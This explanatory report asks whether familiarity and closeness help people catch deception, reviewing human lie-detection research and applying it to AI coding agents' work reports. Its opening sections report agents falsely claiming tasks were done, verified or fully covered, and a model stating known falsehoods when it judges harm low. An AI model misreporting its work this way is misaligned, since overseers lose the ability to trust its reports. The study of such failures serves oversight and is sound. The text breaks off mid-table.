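# Whether closeness and long familiarity help or hinder detecting deception by AI systems

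## What is being asked, and how lie detection is measured

A programmer has worked with the same AI model every day for a year. She gives it a task and an hour later reads its report that the change is finished and all tests passed. (Tests are small programs that check whether software behaves as intended.) Is she better placed to doubt that report than a colleague who started using the model last week? She knows how the model usually writes, which jobs it does well and where it tends to cut corners. But she has also read several hundred reports that turned out fine, or that she never had reason to question, and by now she may only be skimming them.

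Psychologists have studied this question in humans for decades by comparing how well friends, couples and strangers catch each other's lies, with mixed results. The question now has practical importance for AI because people hand whole tasks to AI agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps without a person following each one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the agent's report then often becomes the main account of what happened. Even a true statement about tests may not show that the task was done. In one of their cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository, so the change the user had asked for never arrived.

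### Deception and error

In this report, an AI system deceives a person when its output leads them to a false belief and the system produces that output either because it has this effect or despite having information that contradicts it. Honest errors do not count as deception.

Researchers disagree about how far a definition of deception should depend on what a model believes and intends. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology and requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. That is close to what people ordinarily mean by lying, but an investigator would have to establish what the model believes and intends, which can't be determined from a work report. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) follows a more behavioural definition by Ward and colleagues, in which an algorithm deceives when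 it causes someone to accept a false proposition but does not itself operate as though the proposition were true. This includes omissions and technically true sentences that mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also counts behaviour with no goal behind it, including hallucination, in which a language model fluently states falsehoods. That seems too broad for the present question. A model that gives a wrong date because its training data had the wrong date is ignorant, and catching the error requires knowledge of history rather than familiarity with the model.

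The clause about "information the system holds" is useful because it can be checked. An agent works from a running record of its own commands and their results, and an investigator can compare its report with that record. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve models across 1,140 runs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review collections of files small enough for each model to take in whole. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with about 53% explicitly claiming full coverage and about 28% not mentioning the gap. The criterion's strength is that it needs no theory of intent, but for the same reason it cannot show whether any of these models aimed to create a false belief.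 Anecdotal evidence suggests a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026) about a user whose agent reported on all 80 files it had been given after opening 11.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a better documented case in June 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety and capability document released with the model). A user had asked the model to rebuild a revenue report. The model ran several checks that inspect a program without executing it. It was also supposed to execute the program but didn't, yet it described the work as "verified end-to-end". The user ran the program immediately, and it failed.

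The model's own record contained no run of the program, so the claim went against information the model held. That is enough, even though nothing in the published extract shows an aim to mislead. The report listed the checks behind the claim, none of which was an actual run, and ended by predicting that "the run should go through", although it had claimed that the run had already happened. An attentive reader could have caught this from the text alone, whether or not they had known the model for a year.

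Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses and found 16, a little under 2%, in which the model reported work as done or verified when it was not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Mythos 5.1, reports fewer false claims of completion than in earlier models. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

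Deception is not always easy to distinguish from error. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised the default number of search results a service would return from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page still requested 100. If the agent had already read the page's code, its assurance contradicted information it had. If it had not, the assurance was a mistake.

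### Familiarity, closeness and whose job it is to check

Familiarity is knowledge of how a particular person or system usually behaves, gained through repeated contact. Closeness is felt attachment to, or trust in, a person or system. Closeness can grow with familiarity, but either can easily exist without the other. Someone who has read ten thousand of a model's transcripts for work may know its habits in detail and feel nothing for it, and someone else may trust a chatbot completely after one good conversation about a personal problem.

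Familiarity and closeness may also affect lie detection in different ways. Familiarity might help a person notice when a sender departs from their normal behaviour. Closeness may well give a person a motive to believe the sender, since they have more to lose by finding out that a friend has lied. An experiment that compares friends with strangers changes both familiarity and closeness at once, which is one reason its results are hard to apply to a programmer and her model.

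People also differ in whether checking the AI system is their job. A user wants the work done and checks along the way, if at all. An overseer is a person whose task is to check what an AI system does, such as a reviewer, an auditor or an employee of the developer. The programmer in the opening scene is a user, but she becomes an overseer when her team makes her responsible for approving the agent's changes.

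The distinction affects what the available data can show. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, counts a breakdown between developer and agent only where the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. This rule is sensible for finding clear cases, but it excludes every false report that a user believed. The data therefore cannot show how often users are fooled, and if a group of users grew more trusting, their agents would appear to have improved.

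### The standard experiment

Most studies of human lie detection use the same design. Some participants, the senders, tell the truth or lie, either as the experimenter instructs or by their own choice. Other participants, the judges, see or hear the statements and decide which are lies. Usually half of the statements are lies, so a judge who guesses can expect to be right 50% of the time.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 4,435 senders and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, each under a minute long and from a different sender. Judges had no polygraph, no training and no chance to investigate. They were right 54% of the time on average. More than three quarters of the groups did better than chance, but fewer than one in seven passed 60%, and the best group reached 73%.

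Within that average, judges correctly recognised 61.34% of the truths but only 47.55% of the lies (the paper's abstract gives the second figure as 47%). They called both truths and lies "true" more often than "false", about 57% of the time overall. This leaning, rather than any special skill at spotting honesty, made them right more often about truths and wrong more often about lies. The tendency to judge statements true more often than they are is called truth bias. Levine, a communication researcher, traces the term to work by McCornack and Parks in 1986. In his truth-default theory, people presume honesty until something prompts them to doubt it.

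Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differed mostly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well the judges could tell lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53).

Bond and DePaulo excluded every study in which sender and judge already knew each other, so their well-known 54% accuracy figure applies only to strangers. This exclusion is the most important detail in the paper for the question of familiarity.

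They did include experiments in which judges had some earlier exposure to the sender. In 21 direct comparisons, judges with such exposure were right 55.9% of the time and judges without it 52.3%. Across all the studies, judges also called senders they had seen before truthful more often, 58% of the time against 56%, or 62% against 55% after adjusting for other differences between the studies. So a little exposure seems to have made judges somewhat more accurate and somewhat more believing. The effects are small, and a few minutes of videotape is much less exposure than a marriage or a year of daily work. Still, accuracy and the tendency to believe can rise together, and a single percentage can't separate the two changes.

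### Accuracy, base rates and sensitivity

Overall accuracy depends on the judge and also on what the judge has to assess:

accuracy = (share of truths × truth accuracy) + (share of lies × lie accuracy)

The base rate is the share of statements in a given setting that are lies. With the usual even split, the averages above give an overall accuracy of 0.5 × 61.34 + 0.5 × 47.55, or about 54%. If one statement in ten is a lie, the same judges with the same abilities score 0.9 × 61.34 + 0.1 × 47.55, or about 60%. Someone who believes everything would score 90% and never catch a lie. Levine connects the effect of the base rate on accuracy to a probability model he developed with Park, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the Bond and DePaulo data and considers what the near-universal even split implies.

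Nobody knows the base rate for AI work reports, and estimates depend heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's 2% is the share of everyday uses with a clear failure of one particular kind. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions claim by claim and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful was lower, roughly one in five, judging by the error rates they publish for their automatic detector. They also counted honest mistakes as unfaithful. An even split of truths and lies looks unlikely on any of these counts.

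To compare judges fairly, researchers need a measure that ignores both the base rate and the judge's leaning. This is sensitivity: how well a judge tells lies from truths, apart from any tendency towards one answer. The usual index is d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve with that share of the area under it to the left, measured in standard deviations above or below the middle. A share of 50% gives a z of 0, 84% gives about +1, and 16% gives about −1.

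The idea behind the formula is that every statement seems more or less suspicious to a judge, and that lies seem slightly more suspicious on average. The judge calls a statement a lie when its suspiciousness passes some threshold. A more trusting judge sets a higher threshold, which lowers both hits and false alarms but does not change d′. d′ measures the distance in suspiciousness between the average lie and the average truth, in standard deviations, assuming that both form bell curves of equal width. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell lies from truths. The mean was 0.24 in the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled.

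The table compares two judges, a stranger and a close friend, with a person who believes everything. The stranger labels 48% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, which is almost exactly what the average judge in the meta-analysis does, and has a d′ of −0.05 − (−0.28), or 0.23. The close friend is an invented example who labels 30% of lies and 20% of truths as lies, and has a d′ of −0.52 − (−0.84), or 0.32.

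| | Stranger | Close friend | Believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies | 48% | 30% | 0% |
| Truths called lies | 39% | 20% | 0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.23 | 0.32 | not defined |
| Accuracy, half of statements lies | 54.5% | 55% | 50% |
| Accuracy, one in ten a lie | 59.7% | 75% | 90% |
| Lies missed per 1,000 statements, one in ten a lie | 52 | 70 | 100 |
| Truths doubted per 1,000 statements, one in ten a lie | 351 | 180 | 0 |

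The friend is slightly more sensitive but catches far fewer lies. In the usual experiment the two would score about the same, at 54.5% and 55%. Where one statement in ten is a lie, the friend scores 75% overall and seems a much better judge, but nearly all of that lead comes from believing people who were telling the truth. A study that finds friends "more accurate" therefore does not necessarily show that they are harder to fool. "Better at detecting deception" can mean that a judge catches more of the lies, disbelieves fewer honest speakers, is right more often overall, or separates lies from truths more cleanly, and a judge can do better on some of these measures and worse on others.

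It also matters whether a shortfall lies in the threshold or in the sensitivity, because a judge's threshold can change. If the friend became as suspicious as the stranger and doubted 39% of truths, then with a d′ of 0.32 the friend would catch between 51% and 52% of lies. That is more than the stranger catches, and the difference would reflect the friend's knowledge. A judge without that knowledge could not make up for it by becoming more suspicious.

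Which sense of "better" matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Over the thousand statements in the table, the stranger catches 18 more lies than the friend and raises 171 more false alarms. The stranger is the better choice if a missed lie does more than about nine and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. If one statement in five is a lie, that threshold falls to a little over four. Between people, a false accusation can do great harm, and a friend who is slow to accuse may have the balance about right. For the programmer with her report, a false alarm often means only a few minutes spent running the tests again, while a missed lie may put broken software in front of customers. If she resembles the friend and her new colleague resembles the stranger, the colleague may be the safer person to read the report, despite knowing the model less well and being worse at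 telling its lies from its truths.

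## The case that closeness makes people worse at catching lies

The trusting friend in that comparison was invented, but the communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks argued in 1986 that real partners behave in much the same way. They proposed that as two people grow closer, each becomes more confident of being able to read the other, and that this confidence strengthens truth bias, so they catch fewer of each other's lies.

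Partners understandably feel more confident than strangers in judging each other, because they know each other's stories and habits and share a history.

Confidence in spotting lies can lead to truth bias even when feelings play no part. Suppose one in ten of a man's statements to his partner is a lie, and that she believes she notices nine in ten of his lies and never suspects a true statement. When a statement doesn't make her suspicious, she will put the chance that it is a lie at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1%, and see no reason to check. If she actually notices only three lies in ten, the real chance is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%. Her only mistake is overrating her ability to notice lies. That mistake can also reinforce itself, because every lie she misses looks to her like another honest statement.

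The last step, from truth bias to missed lies, follows directly unless the judge also becomes better at telling lies from truths.

Levine and McCornack tested the chain on romantic couples in 1992 using path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each variable in a proposed sequence affects the next. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) reports that the results supported the chain, because people who were more confident that they could read their partner showed more truth bias and lower accuracy. It adds that nobody had tested the chain on friends.

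Researchers can't assign people to close relationships at random, so any result of this kind may arise because trusting people are the ones who form close relationships and feel confident in them. An effect that runs along a chain of variables also weakens at every link. If the variables affect each other only in sequence, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations at each link. Even if each link had a strength of 0.5, which would be high for this field, closeness would correlate with accuracy at only 0.5 × 0.5 × −0.5, or about −0.13. A researcher would need around 500 judges for a good chance of detecting that, so a study of 50 couples would quite often find nothing even if McCornack and Parks were right about every step.

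### Confidence without accuracy

The best evidence for the first step in the chain comes from research that did not involve lying. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, Swann and Gill (1997) asked one member of each of 57 dating couples to fill in questionnaires about self-esteem, personal qualities, favourite activities and (for the 46 sexually active couples) sexual history. The other member predicted the answers and rated their confidence in each prediction as a percentage.

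Average confidence was around 80% on all four questionnaires. People guessed better than chance, but much less accurately than they thought. On the 37 questions about activities, they believed they had matched their partner's answer exactly about 22 times, but they had done so only about 11 times.

Involvement, which this report calls closeness, raised their confidence more than the length of the relationship did. Swann and Gill measured involvement with questions such as how much people loved their partner and how long they wanted the relationship to last. More involved people were more confident on every questionnaire, while the length of the relationship made a difference only for sexual history. Neither involvement nor length predicted how well someone's guesses followed the pattern of the partner's answers. On a second measure of accuracy, which compares one couple with another, more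 involved people were better at predicting activities.

Couples who feel they don't know each other may break up early, so a sample of long relationships would be left with the confident ones. To rule this out, Swann and Gill also followed 40 college roommates who had not known each other before the semester. Over six weeks, their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%, but their accuracy did not reliably change overall.

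Swann and Gill's explanation is that people feel confident when they have a rich picture of someone, whether or not the details are relevant to the question. For example, knowing that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may make a person surer that the partner has had few lovers. In a third study, they found that people in longer and more involved relationships tended to have richer impressions of each other, and that people with richer impressions tended to be more confident.

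Swann, Silvera and Proske (1995), in *On "knowing your partner"*, had earlier studied a case where such confidence could be dangerous. The US Surgeon General had advised sexually active people to "know your partner" as protection against HIV, and some students took this to mean that sex with someone familiar was safe. In the study, 103 students each asked a student of the opposite sex eight questions about sexual history and drug use, and that student lied in four of the answers. Before the interview, some questioners chatted for ten minutes with the student they would question, while the others sat alone.

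The questioners were right 51.9% of the time, no better than guessing, but estimated that they had been right 70% of the time. They recognised 70.1% of true answers and 33.7% of lies. The ten-minute chat made people like the other student more and feel that they knew them better, but it did not change their accuracy or truth bias. This fits poorly with McCornack and Parks's account, in which feeling that you know someone better should make you believe them more, although ten minutes is too short to form a close relationship. Swann and colleagues suggest that judging each answer as it came kept people focused on the answer rather than the person who gave it.

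A second experiment removed that focus. Students watched a videotape of a woman who had HIV and estimated the probability that she had it. The experimenter had told them that half of the people on such tapes were HIV positive.

| What the students saw | Average estimate that she had HIV |
|---|---|
| A still picture for two seconds | 50.3% |
| The same picture for a minute | 49.7% |
| A minute of her talking about her background and interests | 36.3% |
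| A minute of her describing how she caught the virus | 65.3% |
| Both talks | 60.2% |

A minute of the woman's small talk lowered the students' estimate of her risk by 14 points, although they knew the correct starting figure. To check whether she had revealed anything relevant to her risk, Swann and colleagues cut two remarks that might have been, about growing up in a small town and coming from an upper-middle-class family. A new group of viewers gave similar answers. Students who heard both talks gave an average estimate that was not reliably different from that of students who had seen only a picture, even though she had told them, in tears, about her infection.

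She did not lie to anyone on the tape, so this experiment shows only that irrelevant knowledge about a person can lower suspicion, not that familiarity makes people worse at detecting lies.

### Friends and partners as judges

Van Swol, Malhotra and Braun (2012), in *Deception and Its Detection*, compared friends with strangers when money was at stake. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. In their version only the proposer knew how large the sum was, so the proposer could pass off a low offer as a fair one. The experimenters didn't tell anyone to lie, which makes these lies more lifelike than most in deception research.

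Receivers did not detect deception above chance. Friends showed more truth bias than strangers and were no better at detection. But proposers lied to friends less often than to strangers, so the extra trust was partly deserved. Believing friends more because they lie less is sensible, though it still means missing many of the lies they do tell.

Psychologist Rachele Mazzini found a similar pattern in couples. She had 120 couples from five countries report every day for a week whether they had been dishonest and whether they thought their partner had. According to the University of Copenhagen's *New research identifies the types of dishonesty that occur in a relationship*, which describes her doctoral thesis, dishonesty occurred on fewer than 20% of days. Partners judged most days correctly because most days were honest, but they were often poor at detecting dishonesty when it occurred. The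 study didn't compare partners with strangers, so it doesn't show whether closeness was the cause.

In an experiment Anderson reported in 1999, people judged whether their romantic partner and a stranger were telling the truth about whether they found another person attractive. Morris and colleagues report that partners were less accurate than strangers and more inclined to believe what they heard. The difference was greatest when someone falsely denied finding the other person attractive, a case in which the truth would have hurt.

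Sternglanz and DePaulo (2004), in *Reading nonverbal cues to emotions*, found a similar pattern among friends. They filmed 48 people describing a time they had felt very happy, sad or angry. The speakers showed the emotion clearly half the time and hid it the other half. Another 48 people each watched silent footage of a friend and a stranger and tried to name the emotion. Friends did better than strangers overall. But when speakers were hiding sadness or anger, their closer friends did worse than less close friends.

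Everyone in this comparison was a friend, so it separates closeness from familiarity better than a comparison with strangers can. The closer friends should, if anything, know more about each other, yet they did worse. The hidden sadness and anger may have had nothing to do with the friendship. Morris and colleagues also found that friends lost their advantage in reading emotion when the sender was faking, most of all when the sender was disguising an unpleasant emotion, although their experiment otherwise favoured friends.

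### Reasons not to notice

Motivated inaccuracy means failing to see an unwelcome truth because seeing it would hurt oneself or the relationship. Researchers use it to explain why people who are close should do worst with unwelcome truths in particular, which overconfidence doesn't explain.

According to the psychologists Ickes and Simpson (1997), this should happen only when the partner is thinking or feeling something that threatens the observer or the relationship, and the signs are ambiguous. If the signs are plain, the observer cannot avoid seeing them, and if there is no threat, the observer has no reason to ignore them. Anderson's couples fit this description closely. People hope that a partner's denial of attraction to someone else is true, and the partner's face or tone of voice seldom settles the matter.

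People also tend to tell friends lies that the friends would like to believe. Morris and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of lies to friends were meant to protect the friend's feelings or make the friend feel good, and another 19% to avoid conflict and keep the friendship going. When people lie to strangers, they are more often trying to make themselves look good. So even someone equally skilled at catching lies from friends and strangers might be less inclined to use that skill on friends.

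Le (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, studied couples in which one partner asked the other to change, a situation that tempts people to soften or hide what they think. Perceiving honesty was good for the relationship even when the perception was wrong, so it may be reasonable for couples who want to stay together to be slow to suspect each other.

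Explaining Sternglanz and DePaulo's result requires a milder motive, since the hidden feelings in their study threatened nobody. Morris and colleagues suggest that the motive is respect for a friend's emotional privacy. Someone hiding sadness usually wants others not to notice, and a considerate friend may go along with that without deciding to.

Philosophers have asked whether friendship requires something like this. Simon Keller argued in *Friendship and Belief* (2004) that good friends sometimes form beliefs about each other that careful attention to the evidence would not support. In one of his cases, a woman is about to read her poems at a venue where the poetry is usually poor. Keller thinks a good friend in the audience will expect her poems to be better than the evidence suggests.

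*Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (Sarah Stroud, 2006) considers how people respond to a damaging story about a friend. Stroud argues that good friends, besides keeping quiet or defending the person in public, look harder for flaws in the story, think of more innocent explanations and are slower to conclude that their friend behaved badly. They may end up with a different belief from the one a stranger would form on the same story. Stroud holds that this conflicts with ordinary standards for weighing evidence but is still part of being a friend.

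Friends have more evidence about each other, which probably accounts for some of the charity they show. Years of decent behaviour are a good reason to doubt one ugly story, and giving them due weight isn't bias. But Stroud's friend also works harder to explain away bad news than she would to explain away good news, and a longer record doesn't justify that difference.

If Keller and Stroud are right, a friend who misses a lie may have done nothing wrong as a friend, because checking up on the other person would mean no longer treating that person as friends do.

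### Less skill or more trust?

None of this shows whether closeness makes people less able to tell lies from truths or only readier to believe. The size of the effect on overall accuracy offers a clue, because a greater readiness to believe can leave accuracy almost unchanged. A judge with the average sensitivity in Bond and DePaulo's review (d′ = 0.24) and no bias towards either answer would correctly identify about 55% of lies and 55% of truths. If closeness raised her threshold for suspicion by half a standard deviation without changing her sensitivity, she would catch only 35% of lies but recognise 73% of truths. With equal numbers of each, her overall accuracy would fall only from 54.8% to 54.2%.

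A judge who becomes more trusting can therefore miss a third of the lies she would have caught, while her overall accuracy, the percentage most studies report, hardly changes. So if close judges are clearly less accurate overall on a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, trust alone is unlikely to be the reason unless they believed almost everything.

In Van Swol and colleagues' study, friends believed more than strangers did but were neither better nor worse at detection, which seems to be an effect of trust. In Swann and colleagues' interviews, sensitivity was very low (their figures give a d′ of about 0.1), but it was just as low among people who had sat alone, so acquaintance did not cause it. Anderson's couples are the best candidates for a real loss of sensitivity, because partners were less accurate as well as more believing. Sternglanz and DePaulo's closer friends may also show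 such a loss. They did worse only when speakers hid their sadness or anger, whereas a general reluctance to call a friend sad or angry would have made them miss openly shown emotion too. Still, reluctance might matter only when the signs are faint, and the task was to name emotions on silent film, which is quite different from detecting a lie.

Some evidence also suggests that people close to a liar notice more than they report. In several studies, judges felt less comfortable and more suspicious while watching a liar, even when they then called the liar honest. Morris and colleagues note that this pattern was stronger among friends and romantic partners than among strangers. In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people register lies unconsciously, and detect them better when they worry less about what an accusation would do to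 a relationship or to their own reputation. On that view, closeness mainly makes it riskier to accuse someone of lying. Researchers disagree about whether such indirect signs are more accurate than direct judgments, and Levine is among the skeptics.

If trust is the problem, making people suspicious should help. In *When lovers become leery*, McCornack and Levine (1990) tested this on 107 unmarried couples. They expected moderate suspicion to work best, and found that under certain conditions it substantially improved people's accuracy in detecting a partner's deception. A person's general tendency to be suspicious also mattered. Taken at face value, the result is encouraging because it implies that partners have useful knowledge they don't use until somebody warns them.

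Levine no longer reads it that way. In 2021 he wrote that the warnings had reduced truth bias without removing it. He now holds that suspicion makes people better at judging lies but worse at judging truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out, as he and Kim found when they repeated the work in 2011. If he is right, the warning made people less trusting without improving their overall accuracy. Swann and colleagues' questioners also knew that some answers would be lies, and they still believed 68% of them.

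Levine's later interpretation is probably safer, because it rests on more than one experiment and fits the wider finding that judges differ far more in how suspicious they are than in how well they detect lies. Warnings can still be worthwhile where a missed lie does much more harm than a false alarm.

Some results point the other way. In *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, intimate partners were generally more accurate than friends at detecting both factual and emotional deception. Their accuracy was not significantly related to how good they said their marriage was. If closeness dulled judgment in general, the happiest couples should have done worst.

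There is therefore good evidence that closeness makes people more trusting, but the evidence that it also makes them less perceptive comes mainly from situations where the truth would be painful or the other person plainly wants to hide a feeling.

### What would have to be true of an AI user

McCornack and Parks's chain applies to the programmer who has used one AI model for a year only if long use first makes her confident that she can tell its false reports from its true ones. That is different from confidence that the model is good at programming, and either could grow without the other. Swann and Gill's study of couples suggests that involvement inflates this kind of confidence more than time does, so someone who feels nothing for her tools may be less at risk than a spouse. But six weeks of sharing a room was enough to raise the roommates' confidence. A year of daily reports would also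 give her plenty of rich and irrelevant detail, such as the phrases the model often uses and how it lays out a summary, which may have no connection with whether it ran the tests.

Her confidence would then have to make her accept more reports, including false ones. This seems plausible, because a false report that she never discovers will strengthen her belief that she can spot them. Growing trust between people has at least some justification, since proposers in Van Swol and colleagues' study lied less to friends. But there is no obvious reason why an AI model should mislead a user of one year less often than a user of one week. If her trust grows simply because time has passed, it doesn't reflect a fall in the rate of false reports.

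She may also be less alert than the judges in these experiments, who were asked to decide whether each statement was true. Someone reading a work report isn't asked to do that. Levine observes that when researchers plant an actor among the participants in a study, the real participants almost never suspect it. They haven't been asked to look for deception, and their accuracy is close to zero rather than 54%.

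Her trust would also have to make her worse at catching lies, which it will if she relies on reading the report. If she runs the program every time, she will notice a crash as easily as a sceptic would.

Motivated inaccuracy would require her to have something to lose by finding the falsehood. A false report from an AI model can threaten a deadline or an afternoon's work rather than a marriage, and it may embarrass her if she persuaded her team to adopt the tool. A report that a run "should go through" is ambiguous in the way Ickes and Simpson describe. People attached to a chatbot may have more to lose than she does.

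The duty to read friends charitably, which Keller and Stroud describe, is the part of the case least likely to apply to AI systems, because it arises from friendship. A reviewer whose job is to check an AI model's work does not owe it a charitable reading. If she comes to feel that she does, her employer has a reason to give the next review to someone else.

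## The case that knowing someone well helps

If the employer does pass the next review to someone else, the new reviewer will lack whatever the first one had learned about how the model normally reports its work, which may be a real loss. Vrij explains in *Detecting Lies and Deceit* (2008) that no speech, behaviour or bodily response occurs only when people lie. A judge therefore has to look for departures from how a particular sender usually behaves, known as the sender's behavioural baseline. A long pause before an answer means more from someone who never pauses than from someone who always does, but a stranger can't tell which of them is speaking.

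Morris and colleagues, drawing on 1982 work by the communication researchers Brandt, Miller and Hocking, note that people often spot each other's lies because a phrase or behaviour seems out of the ordinary.

The argument may also explain why strangers do so badly. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) pooled earlier experiments to compare the behaviour that makes people look deceptive with the behaviour that accompanies actual lying. The two largely matched, so judges fail because the signs are weak, and seldom because they rely on the wrong ones. But a sign that is weak across many strangers can still be fairly strong in one person, because people differ so much in how they behave when they are honest.

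### How much a baseline could add

In an invented example, the only sign of lying is the number of times a speaker pauses in a minute. People average six pauses when honest, with a standard deviation of three between people because some are naturally hesitant. Each person's own rate has a standard deviation of only one from occasion to occasion. Lying adds one pause.

A judge's sensitivity is then the effect of lying divided by the spread of everything else that could explain the number of pauses:

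d′ for a stranger = 1 / √(3² + 1²) = 0.32

d′ for someone who knows the speaker's baseline = 1 / √(0² + 1²) = 1

If half the statements were lies and neither judge leaned towards either answer, the stranger would be right 56% of the time and the person who knows the speaker's baseline 69%. Lying affects the speaker the same way in both cases, so the second judge does better only because she doesn't mistake a hesitant person for a liar.

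In the same example, the first few honest samples of the speaker provide most of that advantage. If a judge makes the best use of n samples, her remaining uncertainty about the baseline is 1/(1/9 + n), which replaces 3² in the stranger's formula. One sample would raise her accuracy from 56% to 64%, and four would raise it to 67%. No number of samples could raise it above 69%.

Real judges learn more slowly and follow many signs at once. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a person may be able to learn a baseline in an afternoon, so long acquaintance would add little to it. Years together might, however, add knowledge of how someone behaves when lying. A woman who has caught her brother in a dozen lies may have noticed that he becomes oddly specific about times, but she could learn this only from the lies she discovered.

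### Experiments with honest recordings

Brandt, Miller and Hocking tested the idea in 1980 with judges who had never met the speaker. Judges who first watched recordings of the speaker telling the truth were significantly more accurate than those who did not. Accuracy also rose with the judges' self-monitoring, which is how closely people watch and adjust the impression they make, but the researchers found no sign that the benefit of familiarity depended on it.

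In *Baseline Familiarity in Lie Detection* (1995), judges watched zero, one, two or four samples of a speaker being truthful about the matter in question, and their accuracy rose steadily with the number of samples. There was no sign that more exposure eventually hurt accuracy, although four short samples were unlikely to reveal such an effect. Judges who had seen more samples also called more statements true, so some of the improvement may have come from believing honest speakers more often, but this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

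These experiments separate familiarity from closeness better than any comparison of friends with strangers, since nobody grows attached to a person in a few minutes of videotape. The gains are probably modest, because Bond and DePaulo found a difference of only a few percentage points when they pooled comparisons of this kind. The experimenters also chose samples they knew to be honest, whereas someone who gets to know a colleague over a year can't be sure that everything the colleague said was true. A few undetected lies among hundreds of truths would not distort their sense of how the colleague normally behaves by much. But if the colleague lies most of the time, they will mistake lying for normal behavior, and a new lie will not seem unusual.

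In *Examining the role of speaker familiarity and statement practice on deception detection*, Cash, Spenard and Russell (2024) had participants judge true and false statements by people they already knew, people they had become familiar with during the experiment, and strangers. Participants were more accurate with people they already knew than with strangers. But they were no more accurate with people they already knew than with people they had just become familiar with, which is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

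The participants thought they had judged the people they already knew more accurately than anyone else. Real acquaintance therefore made them more confident than a brief introduction did, but not detectably more accurate. Swann and Gill found much the same in roommates who had shared a room for six weeks. A larger experiment might still show some benefit from knowing a person for longer. Cash and colleagues also found that people were more likely to believe statements the speaker had practised, whether or not the statements were true and however well they knew the speaker.

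Parents provide a harder test, because they have years of exposure to their child but are also about as close to the child as anyone can be. Vrij describes a 1982 study by Morency and Krauss, which found that parents were better than other adults at detecting their own child's lies. Parents do not seem to be better at detecting children's lies in general, since three of the four studies that Vrij reviews found them no better than adults without children when the children were not their own. If Morency and Krauss are right, the parents had learned something specific to their own child, and their affection had not cancelled out that advantage. This is only one study, however, and a parent who knows what the child did that morning may not need to read the child's face to detect a lie.

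### New friends, followed for six months

Studies of people who already know each other can't show how any advantage arose, so Anderson, DePaulo and Ansfield (2002) studied friends at two points during the first six months of their friendship. The friends judged whether each other's life stories were true. Only those who felt close became more accurate over time.

That result has at least two explanations besides friends being better at reading behaviour. Close friends know more about the speaker's life, so they can tell that a story about a brother is false if the speaker has no brother. The speakers may also have become easier to read as they grew comfortable with the listener. Morris and colleagues, who included all three of the earlier researchers, designed their 2016 experiment to address both explanations.

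Researchers recruited 45 pairs of same-sex friends from an introductory psychology course at a university in the southeastern United States. The friends had not known each other before the semester. They came to the laboratory about a month into the friendship and again five months later. In each pair, one person was always the sender and the other the judge.

The sender watched eight film clips while a camera recorded their face. Four were funny and four were distressing, such as a scene in which parents find their child dead. For half the clips the sender showed what they really felt, and for the other half they showed the opposite to fool whoever would watch the recording. The judge sat behind a partition and watched the same clips, then looked at the recordings and guessed whether each expression was real or faked. Judges did this for their friend and for a stranger from another pair.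 Because judges saw only faces in the recordings, knowing facts about the friend's life could not help them.

Over the whole experiment, judges correctly told real expressions from faked ones 61% of the time for friends and 48% for strangers. They were also better at guessing whether friends had been watching something pleasant (62%, against 51% for strangers). Trust alone can't explain the advantage in spotting fakes, because judges were more accurate about friends for both real and faked expressions. If the judges didn't favour either answer, 61% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.56, more than twice the average in Bond and DePaulo's review.

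Friends also noticed differences between each other's real and faked feelings without being asked to. They rated real pleasure as more expressive than faked pleasure, and real displeasure as less expressive than faked displeasure, while ratings of strangers showed no such pattern. Morris and colleagues suggest that friends pick up these small differences because they have seen each other's range of expression. This pattern is probably the study's best evidence that friends judged each other against a baseline.

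The changes over time are less clear. Morris and colleagues counted 25 pairs as close because both friends rated the friendship at six or more out of nine in both sessions. The table gives the share of expressions that judges correctly identified as real or faked. The middle column gives their accuracy when they viewed the first session's recordings again at six months.

| | At one month | At six months, old recordings | At six months, new recordings |
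|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends judging each other | 56% | 56% | 66% |
| The same judges on a stranger | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Less close friends judging each other | 64% | 64% | 60% |
| The same judges on a stranger | 48% | 50% | 55% |

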